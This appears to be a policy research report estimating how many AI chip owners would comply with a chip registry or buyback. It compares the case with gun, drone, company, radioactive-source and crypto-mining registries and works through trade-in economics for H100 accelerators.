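The FAA had forecast 1.9 million hobby drones for 2016 (Rattigan 2016, *FAA 2016 to 2036 Aerospace Forecast released*). Dividing the number of registered hobbyists by that forecast gives 35%, but a hobbyist registers once for any number of drones. If the average registrant had two, the rate would be about 70%.

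A later FAA estimate put the total at 1.1 million, against 873,000 registrations. The FAA had calculated that total from the registrations, according to DroneLife (2018), so the 79% compliance rate these figures imply only reproduces the rate the FAA had assumed. The FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) explains that Congress told the agency in 2018 to commission an outside study of compliance.

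A chip registry would run into the same problem if officials estimated the number of unregistered chips from the number registered.

### Companies, radioactive sources and chemical plants

Most AI chips belong to organizations, which keep accounts and employ people to deal with regulators. But organizations don't always comply either.

The Corporate Transparency Act required most small American companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them. Companies formed before 2024 had until January 1, 2025 to report, and willful violators faced fines of more than $500 a day and up to two years in prison. The Treasury expected about 32.6 million companies to report, and by early December 2024 it had received roughly 10 million reports, or about 30%. Then a federal judge in Texas suspended the rule, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States.

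Nobody will know how many companies would have complied, because many were probably waiting until the last month. Still, a 30% rate so close to the deadline is poor for a free online form. All these companies were already in state records, since companies are formed by filing with a state. Many owners had probably never heard of the new requirement, and those who had could see that the courts might strike it down.

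Radioactive sources, the sealed capsules that hospitals use to treat cancer and factories use to sterilize equipment, are at the other extreme. Since January 2009, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required holders of the most dangerous sources to list them in its National Source Tracking System, including those they already owned. Holders must also report every transfer by the end of the next business day and check their inventory each January.

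Only about 1,400 organizations hold such sources, and each needs a license before it can buy one. The seller also reports the sale, so the records won't match if the buyer fails to report it. Officials therefore have much less need to estimate a total.

The system is weaker for smaller sources. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that its investigators had set up three fake companies and obtained a license for one of them. They altered the license, placed two orders, and got suppliers to commit to selling them enough small sources to add up to a dangerous quantity. Someone who split chip purchases to stay under a reporting limit would be exploiting the same weakness.

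Starting in 2007, the Department of Homeland Security required sites with certain quantities of listed chemicals to file an online report. Tens of thousands did, but the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, did not, although it was on another government list. On April 17, 2013, a fire there set off an explosion of ammonium nitrate that killed 15 people.

The company had told Texas officials that it stored up to 270 tons of the chemical. Homeland Security could have found the plant by comparing its own list with the state's. Federal agencies began comparing such lists after the explosion. An earlier report might not have prevented the disaster, because the federal program covered terrorism and theft, not fire safety.

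### What separates high compliance from low

These cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor matters, but they make some explanations look more plausible than others.

Maximum penalties explain very little about how many owners comply. Failing to register was punishable as a felony in Connecticut and by up to ten years in prison in Canada, but Canada got about three-quarters of its guns registered without prosecuting anyone. The chance of being discovered seems to matter more. The sheriff's office in Cook County, Illinois, which supported the state's law, told WBEZ that it could find an unregistered gun only by searching someone's home or car on suspicion of a crime.

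A penalty for registering late can discourage owners who missed the deadline from registering at all. An owner who registered after the Illinois deadline would have been admitting to possession of an illegal weapon, and one dealer said he wouldn't come forward. The state police kept the registration website open after the deadline, and about 6,000 more people registered in January. A chip registry could avoid this problem by promising not to punish owners who report late but before an inspector contacts them.

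Existing records help a great deal if officials use them. Brazil had a list of most of the guns and their owners, and its compliance rate was the highest of the gun cases. Connecticut had background-check records but decided not to pursue the people in them. Old lists can be inaccurate, however. Canada had about 1.2 million handguns and other restricted weapons on an earlier register, and more than three years after the deadline, owners had re-registered only about half. Some owners surely ignored the rule, but a 1994 study had found many of the old records outdated or wrong. Chipmakers' sales lists will have a similar problem, because they include chips that owners have since scrapped.

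Whether owners depend on a license or supplier appears to influence compliance most strongly. New Zealand's gun owners and holders of radioactive sources both need continuing permission, so they regularly deal with the people who run the registry. Illinois rifle owners also need a state license, but they could renew it without registering their rifles.

The effect of fear of confiscation is harder to judge because the fear was present almost everywhere. Critics in New York and Canada called registration the first step toward confiscation. Brazil's justice minister, Flávio Dino, had to answer the same charge, yet owners there registered nearly all the guns on the army's list. So the fear doesn't always keep compliance low, but it may do so where owners also think they won't be caught. Canada's current gun buyback gives another hint, because owners know that declaring a banned gun means giving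 it up. They declared about half of the estimated total, according to a gun-control group quoted by CFJC Today.

In September 2026 New Zealand moved gun regulation from the police to an independent agency. The minister responsible, Nicole McKee, argues in the New Zealand Government's *New firearms system takes effect* (2026) that people are more likely to comply and report problems when they trust the regulator. It is too early to see any effect on registration.

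### What this suggests for chip owners

The rates below are inferences from these cases, because there is no comparable record for AI chips. They assume a national law that gives owners a year to register, sales records from the chipmakers, and no announced plan to take the chips away.

Large cloud companies would probably register 98% or more of their chips. They are few, have detailed asset records, and want to keep buying chips and winning government contracts. They are also best able to challenge the law in court. If a judge suspended the law, as happened with the company ownership reports, their compliance could quickly fall to almost nothing.

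Smaller cloud companies and AI developers might register 85% to 95% of their accelerators. Most need more chips, and lenders often hold their existing ones as collateral, so someone outside the company already has a list of them. The main risk is that a company has failed or sold its servers. This estimate should fall if the first comparison with sales records shows many buyers nobody can contact.

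A compliance rate of 70% to 90% seems likely for universities. American universities must already take inventory, at least every two years, of equipment they buy with federal grants. But individual laboratories buy servers too, and the central office may not know which chips are inside. Making registration a condition of new research grants would push the rate toward the top of the range.

Compliance is much harder to predict among ordinary firms, such as a bank or a drug company with a few servers. An estimate of 50% to 80% allows for many that never hear about the rule. The company ownership reports suggest a lower figure, but compliance could be higher if server makers sent each customer a form with the serial numbers already filled in.

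People and small businesses with one or two second-hand chips resemble the gun and drone owners. They may be hard to find, and they need nothing from Nvidia. Perhaps 5% to 30% would register. A drone-style registry with a simple form and a tiny fee might raise that share, and a rumor of confiscation would probably lower it.

Smugglers and their customers would truthfully register almost none of their chips. Some might register them at a false address to make the chips look legal, which would raise the apparent compliance rate.

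All these estimates should be lower if registration comes as part of a plan like the MIRI draft treaty, which would move registered chips into monitored facilities. The draft does offer compensation, but chip owners could read in the treaty that their chips would be taken, whereas gun owners could only suspect that confiscation would follow. A trial in one state or one industry, checked against sales records, would be much better evidence than any comparison with guns.

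### Counting owners or counting computing power

A chip registry could miss most owners and still cover nearly all the computing power. The example below uses Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, which comes to about 18.2 million H100 equivalents when Chinese companies and smuggled chips are left out. Epoch's figures support the first row. In the other rows, the numbers of owners and their shares of capacity are invented. The compliance rates are invented in every row and fall within or just outside the ranges above.

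| Owners | Number | H100e | Share that register | H100e registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies | 5 | 14,200,000 | 100% | 14,200,000 |
| Smaller clouds and AI developers | 100 | 3,720,000 | 90% | 3,348,000 |
| Universities | 500 | 100,000 | 80% | 80,000 |
| Ordinary firms | 1,500 | 150,000 | 60% | 90,000 |
| Small holders | 20,000 | 50,000 | 10% | 5,000 |
| Total | 22,105 | 18,220,000 | 15% | 17,723,000 |

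Only 15% of owners register, but they have 97% of the computing power. The law could therefore accurately be called a success, even though most owners ignored it.

Small holders make up 96% of the owners who fail to register, but they have only 9% of the unregistered capacity. Ten smaller cloud providers and AI developers own three-quarters of the unregistered capacity. An agency with a few investigators should start with those ten companies, even though finding all of them would barely change the share of owners registered.

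Exempting small holders would raise the share of owners who comply from 15% to 66%, while compliance measured by capacity would stay at about 97%. This is a good argument for a reporting threshold, despite the risk that buyers would split purchases to stay below it.

The calculation assumes that the companies that don't register are of average size for their group. If the ten unregistered cloud companies and developers were twice the average size, the registry would cover 95% of capacity instead of 97%. Adding Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e to the original example lowers coverage to 94%, and adding the top of Epoch's range, 1.6 million, lowers it to 89%.

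Even if 97% of capacity were registered, nearly 500,000 H100e would remain unregistered. That would be enough for almost five clusters of 100,000 H100e, although most of it would belong to firms that had simply failed to file.

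## What happened when governments tried to count or retire computing machines?

Governments have much less experience registering computers than guns, but since 2019 several have tried to license, count or remove large numbers of computers, mostly to control cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that make trillions of guesses a second at a numerical puzzle, and whoever finds an answer first earns new coins. Like AI, mining takes a lot of electricity and racks of chips that can sit in almost any industrial building.

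### Mining registries in Russia and Iran

Russia legalized cryptocurrency mining in late 2024 and told companies and sole proprietors to join a Federal Tax Service register. Individuals can stay off it if they use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, according to www1.ru's *Over 1,000 miners registered in the Federal Tax Service register* (2025). But all miners have to report the coins they receive each month, and registered miners also have to disclose their wallet addresses.

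Russia's register of crypto miners had just over 1,000 names in May 2025. By February 2026, 1,500 companies and sole proprietors and 4,000 individuals were reporting to the tax service, according to MEXC's *Over 5,500 crypto miners come out of the shadow economy* (2026). CryptoRank's *More than 5,500 new miners register crypto operations with Russia’s tax service* gives an estimate that two-thirds of mining operations were still unregistered. If each operation is one miner, Russia had about 16,500 miners. The registered share of computing power could be quite different from one-third, because one industrial site can have more machines than thousands of hobbyists.

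The maximum fine for ignoring the rules was only 40,000 rubles, or about $500, according to another MEXC article. A draft law for 2026 would raise it to 2.5 million rubles for large or organized illegal mining and add prison terms of up to five years.

Russian officials have also started looking for miners through their electricity use. The Defiant's *Russia Sets Up National Registry to Track Crypto-Mining Equipment* describes a second registry that records the type and capacity of mining hardware and links these records to power data, so that officials can spot unusually high loads. In August 2026 the parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), warned people in regions that ban mining that the tax service and prosecutors receive reports of excessive power use in residential areas. The technology site CNews (2026) reported that a company founded by a Krasnoyarsk legislator had mined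 illegally in a forest while posing as a bee farm.

Power use is a much weaker clue to hidden accelerators than to hidden mining machines. The table compares approximate figures for a typical recent mining machine with figures for an H100 server priced at $25,000 a chip.

| | Mining machine | Eight-H100 server |
|---|---|---|
| Price of hardware | $3,500 | $200,000 |
| Power | 3.5 kW | 10 kW |
| Hardware per kilowatt | $1,000 | $20,000 |

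A million dollars' worth of hidden mining machines would draw about a megawatt, while H100s of the same value would draw only 50 kilowatts. Russia's exemption for individuals is equivalent to a constant draw of 8.3 kilowatts, so an H100 server that was busy most of the time could fall below it.

Iran began licensing cryptocurrency miners in 2019 and charged the licensed ones far more for electricity than households and factories paid. In May 2021 President Hassan Rouhani said that about 85% of mining was unlicensed. He was suspending all mining for four months because of blackouts and had a motive to blame illegal miners, so the figure may be too high. Still, Iranian miners could save a lot of money by staying unlicensed. A chip registry that came with higher fees or power prices would give owners the same reason to avoid it.

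### China's mining ban

China was the world's biggest Bitcoin mining country until 2021, when the government banned mining altogether. Many miners left for Kazakhstan and other countries. Bitcoin's total computing speed fell by about half that summer but had recovered by the end of the year, so the ban did little to reduce the number of machines in use worldwide.

Some miners stayed in China after the 2021 ban or came back later. *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, a Reuters report copied on LexisNexis, states that China's share of world mining fell to zero after the ban. But *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China* (Morris, 2022) cites a University of Cambridge estimate of 21% for December 2021. By the end of October 2025, China's share was 14%, the third largest in the world. Bitcoin News puts that at 145 exahashes (145 billion billion guesses) a second, which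 would take about 725,000 machines making 200 trillion guesses a second each.

China's share fell between 2021 and 2025, but the amount of mining there probably rose. The whole network ran at roughly 175 exahashes a second in December 2021, and China's 21% share was about 37. The 2025 figure for China is about four times as high, though the two estimates come from different groups. Newer machines are faster, so the number of machines must have grown less than the amount of mining.

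### Why nobody can count AI chips this way

Outsiders can estimate illegal mining because miners have to publish their answers to get paid. Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle about every two weeks so that somebody finds an answer every ten minutes on average. The speed of the whole network is

*H* = *D* × 2^32 / *T*

where *H* is the number of guesses per second, *D* is the published difficulty and *T* is the average number of seconds between answers. With a difficulty of 144 trillion and an answer every 600 seconds, the network makes about 1,031 exahashes a second. This matches the Chinese figures, since 145 is 14% of 1,031.

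The formula counts every machine that is mining, including undeclared ones, but it can't show where they are. To locate them, the Cambridge researchers use data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their machines and share the rewards. A pool can see its members' internet addresses. Miners can disguise their location by connecting through another country, so the drop to zero in China may be partly due to miners hiding where they were.

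Researchers can estimate undeclared mining by subtracting declared mining from the national total. In China, all mining is undeclared. Russia has 15.51% of the Bitcoin network's computing power, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*, or about 160 exahashes a second. Russian officials could compare that figure with the capacity in their equipment registry.

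AI work leaves no such public trace. A company can train a model on 10,000 chips without publishing anything, and can use or sell the model without strangers confirming the result. A government therefore has to estimate the total number of accelerators from chipmakers' sales, as Epoch AI does.

Sales figures can also give hints about mining in individual countries. Coinspeaker reports that Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022. That supports the estimates that mining there has revived, although some buyers may have sent their machines abroad. Accelerator makers' accounts could show a similar change, but only where the makers or their distributors sell openly.

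### The 2024 US survey of miners

In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US Department of Energy's statistics office, announced a mandatory emergency survey of bitcoin miners' energy use. It covered 82 companies. The survey lasted less than a month after the first data arrived:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 5 | EIA begins collecting data |
| February 22 | Riot Platforms, a large mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sue |
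| February 23 | A court blocks the survey for 14 days |
| March 1 | EIA settles and agrees to withdraw the survey |

The miners argued that the survey would force them to reveal proprietary information that EIA had no authority to collect, KERA News (2024) reported. They also disputed the agency's claim of an emergency, which had let it skip the usual public comment period. Riot said the urgency conflicted with the energy secretary's earlier hint that the reporting would follow standard procedures, according to Fortune (2024).

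The law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) called the settlement "very favorable" to the miners. NCLA, the legal group that represented the miners, said EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had received and to allow 60 days of public comment on any new proposal. Because the data is gone, nobody can calculate a compliance rate. Rowe (2024) reported that the settlement came a week after the miners won their delay, so the court never made a final ruling on whether EIA could require the information.

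The case is a warning more about procedure than about registries in general. A chip registry would face richer opponents with at least as many trade secrets to protect. Allowing time for public comment would delay the registry by a few months but remove one of the easiest grounds for a lawsuit.

### The 2024 proposal to report large clusters

The Commerce Department had more success with a survey it sent out the same month. On January 26, 2024, it required companies it had identified as likely developers of powerful AI models to answer questions about their work. That September, it proposed turning the survey into regular reports, which anyone with a large enough computing cluster would also have to file.

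The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), set two reporting thresholds. Developers would have to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and owners would have to report any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and whose machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits a second. At the H100's 16-bit speed, such a cluster would need about 101,000 chips. The proposal didn't specify a number format, and at 8-bit speed about half as many would be enough. Even the lower figure is more than 3,000 times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty.

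Companies above either threshold would notify Commerce every quarter, including about their plans for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer its questions. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded a threshold, and that new reports would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The executive order behind the proposal called for each cluster's location and total computing power, far less detail than a list of serial numbers.

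The wording had two possible gaps for old chips. The duty applied to companies "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. Commerce said that companies that had already developed one would have to report, but an owner that had finished building its cluster and planned no others might have argued otherwise. The connection-speed requirement could also have excluded older hardware. Many A100 servers have 200-gigabit links, so if officials had measured each link separately, a cluster of them would not have counted, whatever its size.

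The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports and inspect records and premises to assess whether American industry can support national defense. It also restricts publication of what companies submit, which partly addresses the concern about trade secrets. President Biden told Commerce to use this power in his October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce finished the rule.

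Nobody therefore knows how many cluster owners would have complied. Compliance would probably have been high, because Commerce was dealing with at most 15 well-resourced companies and already knew who most of them were. A future administration could propose requiring similar reports without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the relevant parts of the act in force. To reach smaller clusters, it would have to lower the threshold substantially and deal with many more owners, including some unknown to it.

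### China's order to remove foreign AI chips

The only known order to take accelerators out of data centers comes from China. In late 2025 Chinese regulators told new data center projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case about projects that were further along.

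The report relies on two anonymous sources, who didn't know whether the order applied nationwide. The order could affect many projects, since most Chinese data centers have received some state money. But a project that is less than 30% complete may not have installed any chips yet, so the order probably prevented the purchase of more chips than it removed. The sources' only example was a project in the northwest that was suspended before construction began. They didn't mention any compensation, and there is no public count of the chips removed.

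The order was part of a longer campaign. In August 2025 regulators had asked Chinese companies to stop ordering Nvidia's AI chips, according to a Reuters article republished by LexisNexis. Officials also want companies to put new data centers where the government can see more of what they do, and have warned that licenses will otherwise take longer, according to The Information's *China Tightens Control Over AI Data Centers*. Constantin (2026) reported in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* that in June 2026 the government was drafting a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centers. The network would get at least 80% of its core technology, including AI chips, from Chinese suppliers.

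A year after the order, Nvidia chips were still common in China. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents, which found over $3 billion in projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips, some backed by local governments. That total includes buildings and projects that may never be finished. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still accounted for 34% of AI chip shipments in China in the first half of 2026. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes continued purchases at a national supercomputing center.

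Some of these buyers may be ignoring the order, but others may have private funding or an exemption for a project that was nearly finished. It will also be hard to tell how much of any future decline Beijing caused. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives because of new American restrictions, according to Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026).

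Other governments could also use public funding as leverage, particularly with universities and state-backed AI projects. It would be less effective with American cloud companies that pay for their own data centers. Beijing wanted to replace foreign chips, not reduce computing power, and the reported order did not require anyone to destroy the chips they removed, so a project could have sold its Nvidia chips to a private company. A government that wanted to shrink the installed base would have to take possession of the chips or make sure that owners destroyed them.

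## Would paying owners to trade in old chips work?

A government can offer to buy working accelerators to get them out of private hands. The price matters because an H100 that still earns money is worth thousands of dollars to its owner.

### What an owner would accept

An owner who cares only about money accepts a payment *P* when

*P* > *E* + *S* − *L*

where *E* is what the chip should earn from now on after power and hosting costs, *S* is its resale value when the owner stops using it, and *L* is the expected cost of keeping it illegally. If no law forbids keeping the chip, *L* is zero, and the payment also has to beat what other buyers would offer today.

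Most of an H100's value comes from rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an hourly rate of $2.74 for actual transactions in mid-October and a median advertised rate of $3.53. The example below uses the $2.74 rate and assumes that customers rent the chip 60% of the time. It also assumes that rents fall by 18% a year, as A100 rents have since 2020, and that power and hosting cost $0.70 an hour around the clock, which is the A100's $0.40 scaled up for the H100's higher power use. The last row discounts future income by 10% a year.

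| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $2.74 | $2.25 | $1.84 |
| Income | $14,401 | $11,809 | $9,684 |
| Power and hosting | $6,132 | $6,132 | $6,132 |
| Earnings | $8,269 | $5,677 | $3,552 |
| Value today | $7,518 | $4,692 | $2,668 |

The three years of earnings are worth $14,878 today. If the owner can then sell the chip for $5,000, the sale adds $3,757 in present value, for a total of about $18,600. This is close to the second-hand price of $18,500 in March 2026. HOBI, a company that resells old hardware, gives a range of $15,000 to $20,000 in *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*.

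The close match is partly luck. If customers rented the chip 70% of the time, it would be worth $23,700 to its owner, and at the advertised rent it would be worth $27,300. Each extra ten cents an hour in rent adds about $1,100 to the chip's value.

A ban lowers the price an owner will accept. Suppose an owner who illegally keeps an H100 has a 20% chance of getting caught, and would then lose the chip and pay a $10,000 fine. *L* is 20% of $28,600, or about $5,700, so the owner should accept anything above $12,900. If the chip is on a registry and inspectors are certain to notice it is missing, *L* exceeds the chip's value, and the owner should hand it in for nothing. An accurate registry would therefore make a buyback much cheaper, unless the law required the government to pay full value.

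### The bill for 100,000 chips

Without a ban, an offer of $20,000 a chip would attract the owner in the example but not one whose H100s are busier. Buying 100,000 chips at that price would cost $2 billion. Administration might add 10%, bringing the total to $2.2 billion, or $22,000 a chip.

The cost of removing one H100e, divided by the years the chips would otherwise have stayed in use, is about $7,300 per year if they had three years left and $3,700 if they had six.

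At the 2025 rate, chipmakers sell 100,000 H100e in less than four days. A buyback of that size would therefore make sense only for chips that officials cannot control any other way. Buying the roughly 2.5 million H100e that Epoch AI could not assign to a named owner would cost $55 billion at $22,000 each.

Judging the program by H100e per dollar would also be a mistake. At their bulk price, V100s cost only about $475 per H100e, so officials trying to meet that target would buy them first, even though V100s run large language models far less well than their nominal speed suggests. Setting a separate price for each chip model would avoid this, as long as officials based the prices on what the chips can do.

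The buyback price would also need frequent updates. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports that second-hand H100s sold for as much as $50,000 during the shortage of mid-2024, when an offer of $20,000 would have attracted almost nobody. A government also can't count on chips getting cheaper if it waits. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that each new generation, arriving every 12 to 18 months, reduces what anyone will pay for old chips. Most market observers expected H100 rents to fall steeply for that reason, according to SemiAnalysis, but rents then recovered. Tying the offer to a rental index would keep it roughly in line with the market but leave the total cost uncertain.

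### Evidence from gun buybacks

The largest gun buybacks paid owners for guns their government had just banned. Australia, New Zealand and Canada each ran one after a mass shooting.

| | Australia, 1996–97 | New Zealand, 2019 | Canada, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 644,000 handed in | 61,332 handed in or modified | 142,000 declared, collected or destroyed |
| Estimated share of banned guns | 40% to 80% | 26% to 112% | About half of those owned by individuals |
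| Compensation | A$304 million | NZ$104 million | C$249 million budgeted |
| Administration | A$63 million | NZ$35 million | |

Administration added 21% to the cost of compensation in Australia's gun buyback and 34% in New Zealand's. The Australian costs come from doc.surf's *Gun buyback program*. New Zealand's come from *$139m gun buyback a disaster from start to finish*, a press release from ACT, a political party that opposed the program. The press release says administration cost almost twice its budget.

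Collecting chips should cost less, relative to their value, than collecting guns. New Zealand's gun buyback held 605 collection events, each typically needing at least 16 police staff and nine contractors, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme*. An H100 is worth far more than most guns, and a server usually holds eight of them. Britain's 1997 handgun buyback spent about £8 million on administration, or 9% of the £90 million it paid in compensation, which is close to the 10% in the chip example.

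New Zealand's range goes above 100% because the police had estimated there were between 55,000 and 240,000 banned guns. The Office of the Auditor-General could not reach a conclusion about compliance.

The Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026) gives a total of over 142,000 guns. This total combines about 68,000 that individuals had declared, 61,900 that businesses had claimed and 12,000 that the program had already destroyed, so it is not a count of guns collected. The program ended in October 2026, and the government had not published a final number by November, according to the gun-control group PolySeSouvient's *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026). About 8,600 declared guns remained uncollected in Alberta and Saskatchewan, where provincial laws kept the program from operating.

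Some Canadian gun owners may be waiting for the courts. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban, and owners will have legal protection until 90 days after it rules, probably in 2027. An owner who expects the ban to fall has little reason to give up a gun now, even for money. Chip owners would have the same reason to wait if a chip ban were still being challenged in court.

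Gun buybacks in American cities, which weren't backed by a ban, have collected few guns. Reuter and Mouzos's *Australia* (2003) describes a Pittsburgh-area program that collected 7,184 guns in eight years, paying the equivalent of $50 for a handgun and $25 for a rifle or shotgun. At $50 a gun, a $100,000 budget would buy barely 1% of the guns in a city of 250,000 people. This suggests that a token payment for chips would achieve very little. It doesn't show that a voluntary chip buyback would fail at market prices, because the gun payments were low.

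Even the large Australian program mostly collected guns that criminals had seldom used. Reuter and Mouzos found modest effects on violent crime and suicide. The program's main aim was to prevent mass shootings, and there were none in the next five years, but they are so rare that this is weak evidence that the program worked. A chip buyback might also collect the less worrying chips, such as those in a bank's spare servers, while anyone running a secret training project refused to sell.

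### Broken chips

Owners first trade in whatever they value least. In American city gun buybacks, people handed in many guns that used unusual or obsolete ammunition and few of the pistols that young offenders preferred. A flat price of $20,000 per H100 would first attract broken H100s.

Officials could run each chip through a standard test and pay full price only if it passed. New Zealand did something similar in its gun buyback, paying 95% of the list price for a gun in near-new condition and 25% for one in poor condition. Officials would also need to check each chip's serial number against makers' sales records, because somebody could otherwise hand in a counterfeit.

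A small payment for broken chips is still worthwhile if a repair shop could fix them. The payment has to be well below the price of a working chip but above what a parts dealer would pay.

### Chips that owners would have scrapped anyway

The best evidence on paying people to do what they were about to do anyway comes from cars. In the summer of 2009, the US government's Car Allowance Rebate System (Cash for Clunkers) gave people $3,500 or $4,500 toward a more efficient new car if they traded in an old one for scrapping. The program spent nearly $3 billion on about 680,000 trades in less than two months.

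Economists compared sales with what would probably have happened without the program. Shanjun Li, Joshua Linn and Elisheba Spiller estimated that about 45% of the spending went to people who would have bought a new car in those two months anyway. Mark Hoekstra, Steven Puller and Jeremy West put this share at about 60%, and found that the other buyers had moved their purchases forward by no more than eight months. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi estimated that the program added about 370,000 sales in July and August. They found that lower sales afterward had offset almost all of the increase by the following March.

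If 45% of the chips in a buyback would have been scrapped anyway, the cost of removing one H100e for a year would rise from $7,300 to $13,300. For H100s, 45% is probably too high, because the car studies measure when people bought new cars, not how much longer the old ones would have stayed on the road. Without the program, many of the old cars would have gone to other drivers, and an H100 that its owner no longer needs will go to another user as long as it sells for $18,500. V100s, at $60 each, are much more likely to be recycled anyway.

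The government could therefore offer close to the market price for recent chips and only a small disposal fee for models that owners are already throwing away. It could also ask for proof of recent use, such as hosting bills for the past year. The car program accepted only drivable cars that their owners had registered and insured for at least a year.

### Imports and resale

A buyback price above the market price would attract chips from elsewhere. If the government paid $25,000 when second-hand H100s cost $18,500 abroad, a dealer could make $52,000 on each eight-chip server, before shipping and duties. Reuter and Mouzos also point out that a gun buyback sets a minimum resale price, which makes buying a gun less risky and can encourage theft.

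Second-hand prices vary so widely that even a carefully chosen trade-in price could be too generous. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) lists refurbished 40-gigabyte A100s at around $7,800 from specialist sellers, while one Reddit user reported seeing them on eBay for $2,000 to $4,000. If officials paid the specialists' price, a dealer could buy chips on eBay, trade them in and make several thousand dollars on each.

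New Zealand's gun buyback had trouble because it paid different prices for the same goods. It paid dealers only the wholesale cost of their stock, but closer to the retail price for their personal guns. About 20% of dealers handed in personal guns at public collection events before the police barred dealers from them. The police accepted that those guns were not shop stock, and planned to review the payments.

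The most direct way to keep people from importing chips to sell to the program is to accept only chips that were in the country before the government announced it, with an invoice or registry entry as proof. This would also exclude most smuggled chips, whose owners lack such documents. American gun buybacks promise anonymity so that people can hand in guns they hold illegally. A chip program could also accept chips without documents, but at a lower price, set below what they would sell for abroad.

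If the goal is to reduce the number of ungoverned chips worldwide, buying imported chips still has some value, because it leaves fewer in other countries. But imports could use up the budget before domestic owners trade in their chips.

### Waiting for a better offer

An owner who expects a buyback next year may keep chips they would otherwise have recycled this year. Storing a server costs little, and after one buyback owners may expect another. Reuter and Mouzos compare buybacks to paying farmers to stop growing coca, which can encourage them to grow more of it.

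An offer that falls over time would encourage owners to trade in sooner. The H100 in the example earns its owner about $690 a month in the first year, so the owner gains by waiting unless the offer drops by at least that much each month, or roughly 3.5% of an initial $20,000 offer.

The government would also have to keep to its deadline. Canada did close its compensation offer to individuals on March 31, 2026, after 37,869 owners had come forward (Government of Canada, *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing*, 2026). But it has extended the amnesty from prosecution four times, so owners could reasonably doubt the next deadline.

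### Cash, credit, leases or cheaper hosting

A cash buyback is the easiest arrangement to explain, but the owner can spend the money on more chips. The table compares it with others for the H100 in the example.

| Arrangement | Cost to the government | Old chip | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $20,000 | Government takes it | Money for any purpose |
| Credit toward a governed chip | $20,000 | Government or maker takes it | A discount on a faster chip |
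| Sale and leaseback | Whatever it adds to the maker's price | Stays in use until the lease ends | Cash now and use of the chip for a fixed term |
| Half-price hosting | About $3,100 a year | Moves to an inspected building | The same chip and lower bills |

Hosting subsidies are the cheapest option in the short term. Half-price hosting for 100,000 chips would cost about $307 million a year, or $920 million over three years, compared with $2.2 billion for the buyback. Hosting is a good choice for a government that wants to inspect chips, but it would not reduce the number in use, since the chips would keep running. Owners might also move them out when the subsidy ended unless a law stopped them.

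Leasing works best for chips that makers have not sold yet. The maker remains the owner, so it has a commercial reason to keep track of each chip and a contractual right to get it back. If a chip has already been sold, the maker would have to buy it and lease it back. Many equipment leases let the customer buy the hardware at the end, and a government would need to ban this option.

Credit has the advantage of helping owners replace something they still need. The closest precedent is an American program to replace cesium irradiators, which hospitals use to treat blood before transfusions. These machines contain radioactive cesium that terrorists could use in a dirty bomb. Since 2014 the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, has offered to remove them for free and pay up to about half the price of an X-ray machine that does the same job. In 2018 Congress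 set a goal of eliminating cesium blood irradiators by the end of 2027 but kept participation voluntary. The program had replaced more than 100 devices by the early 2020s.

Cesium takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, so waiting would have been a poor way to get rid of the irradiators. But hospitals had a much stronger reason to cooperate than chip owners would, because an old irradiator is expensive to dispose of, while an H100 is still valuable. Chip owners would probably want more than free removal and a discount.

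Governments have also paid for owners to have banned goods altered instead of surrendering them. New Zealand paid gunsmiths up to NZ$300 per gun to make guns legal. This option was available only for the program's last three months, and gunsmiths had modified 2,717 guns by December 21, 2019, just after the program ended. Canada's business program offers C$400 or C$700 for permanently deactivating a gun, according to the Government of Canada's *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program for businesses re-opens* (2026). A chip program could similarly pay for retrofits once engineers have designed ones that work.

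### Compensation in the MIRI draft

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments could buy chips and move them to monitored facilities, or let owners keep control of chips housed there. Governments could also offer incentives such as subsidized electricity. The main aim of this part of the treaty is to bring chips under inspection, so governments would not have to destroy working ones.

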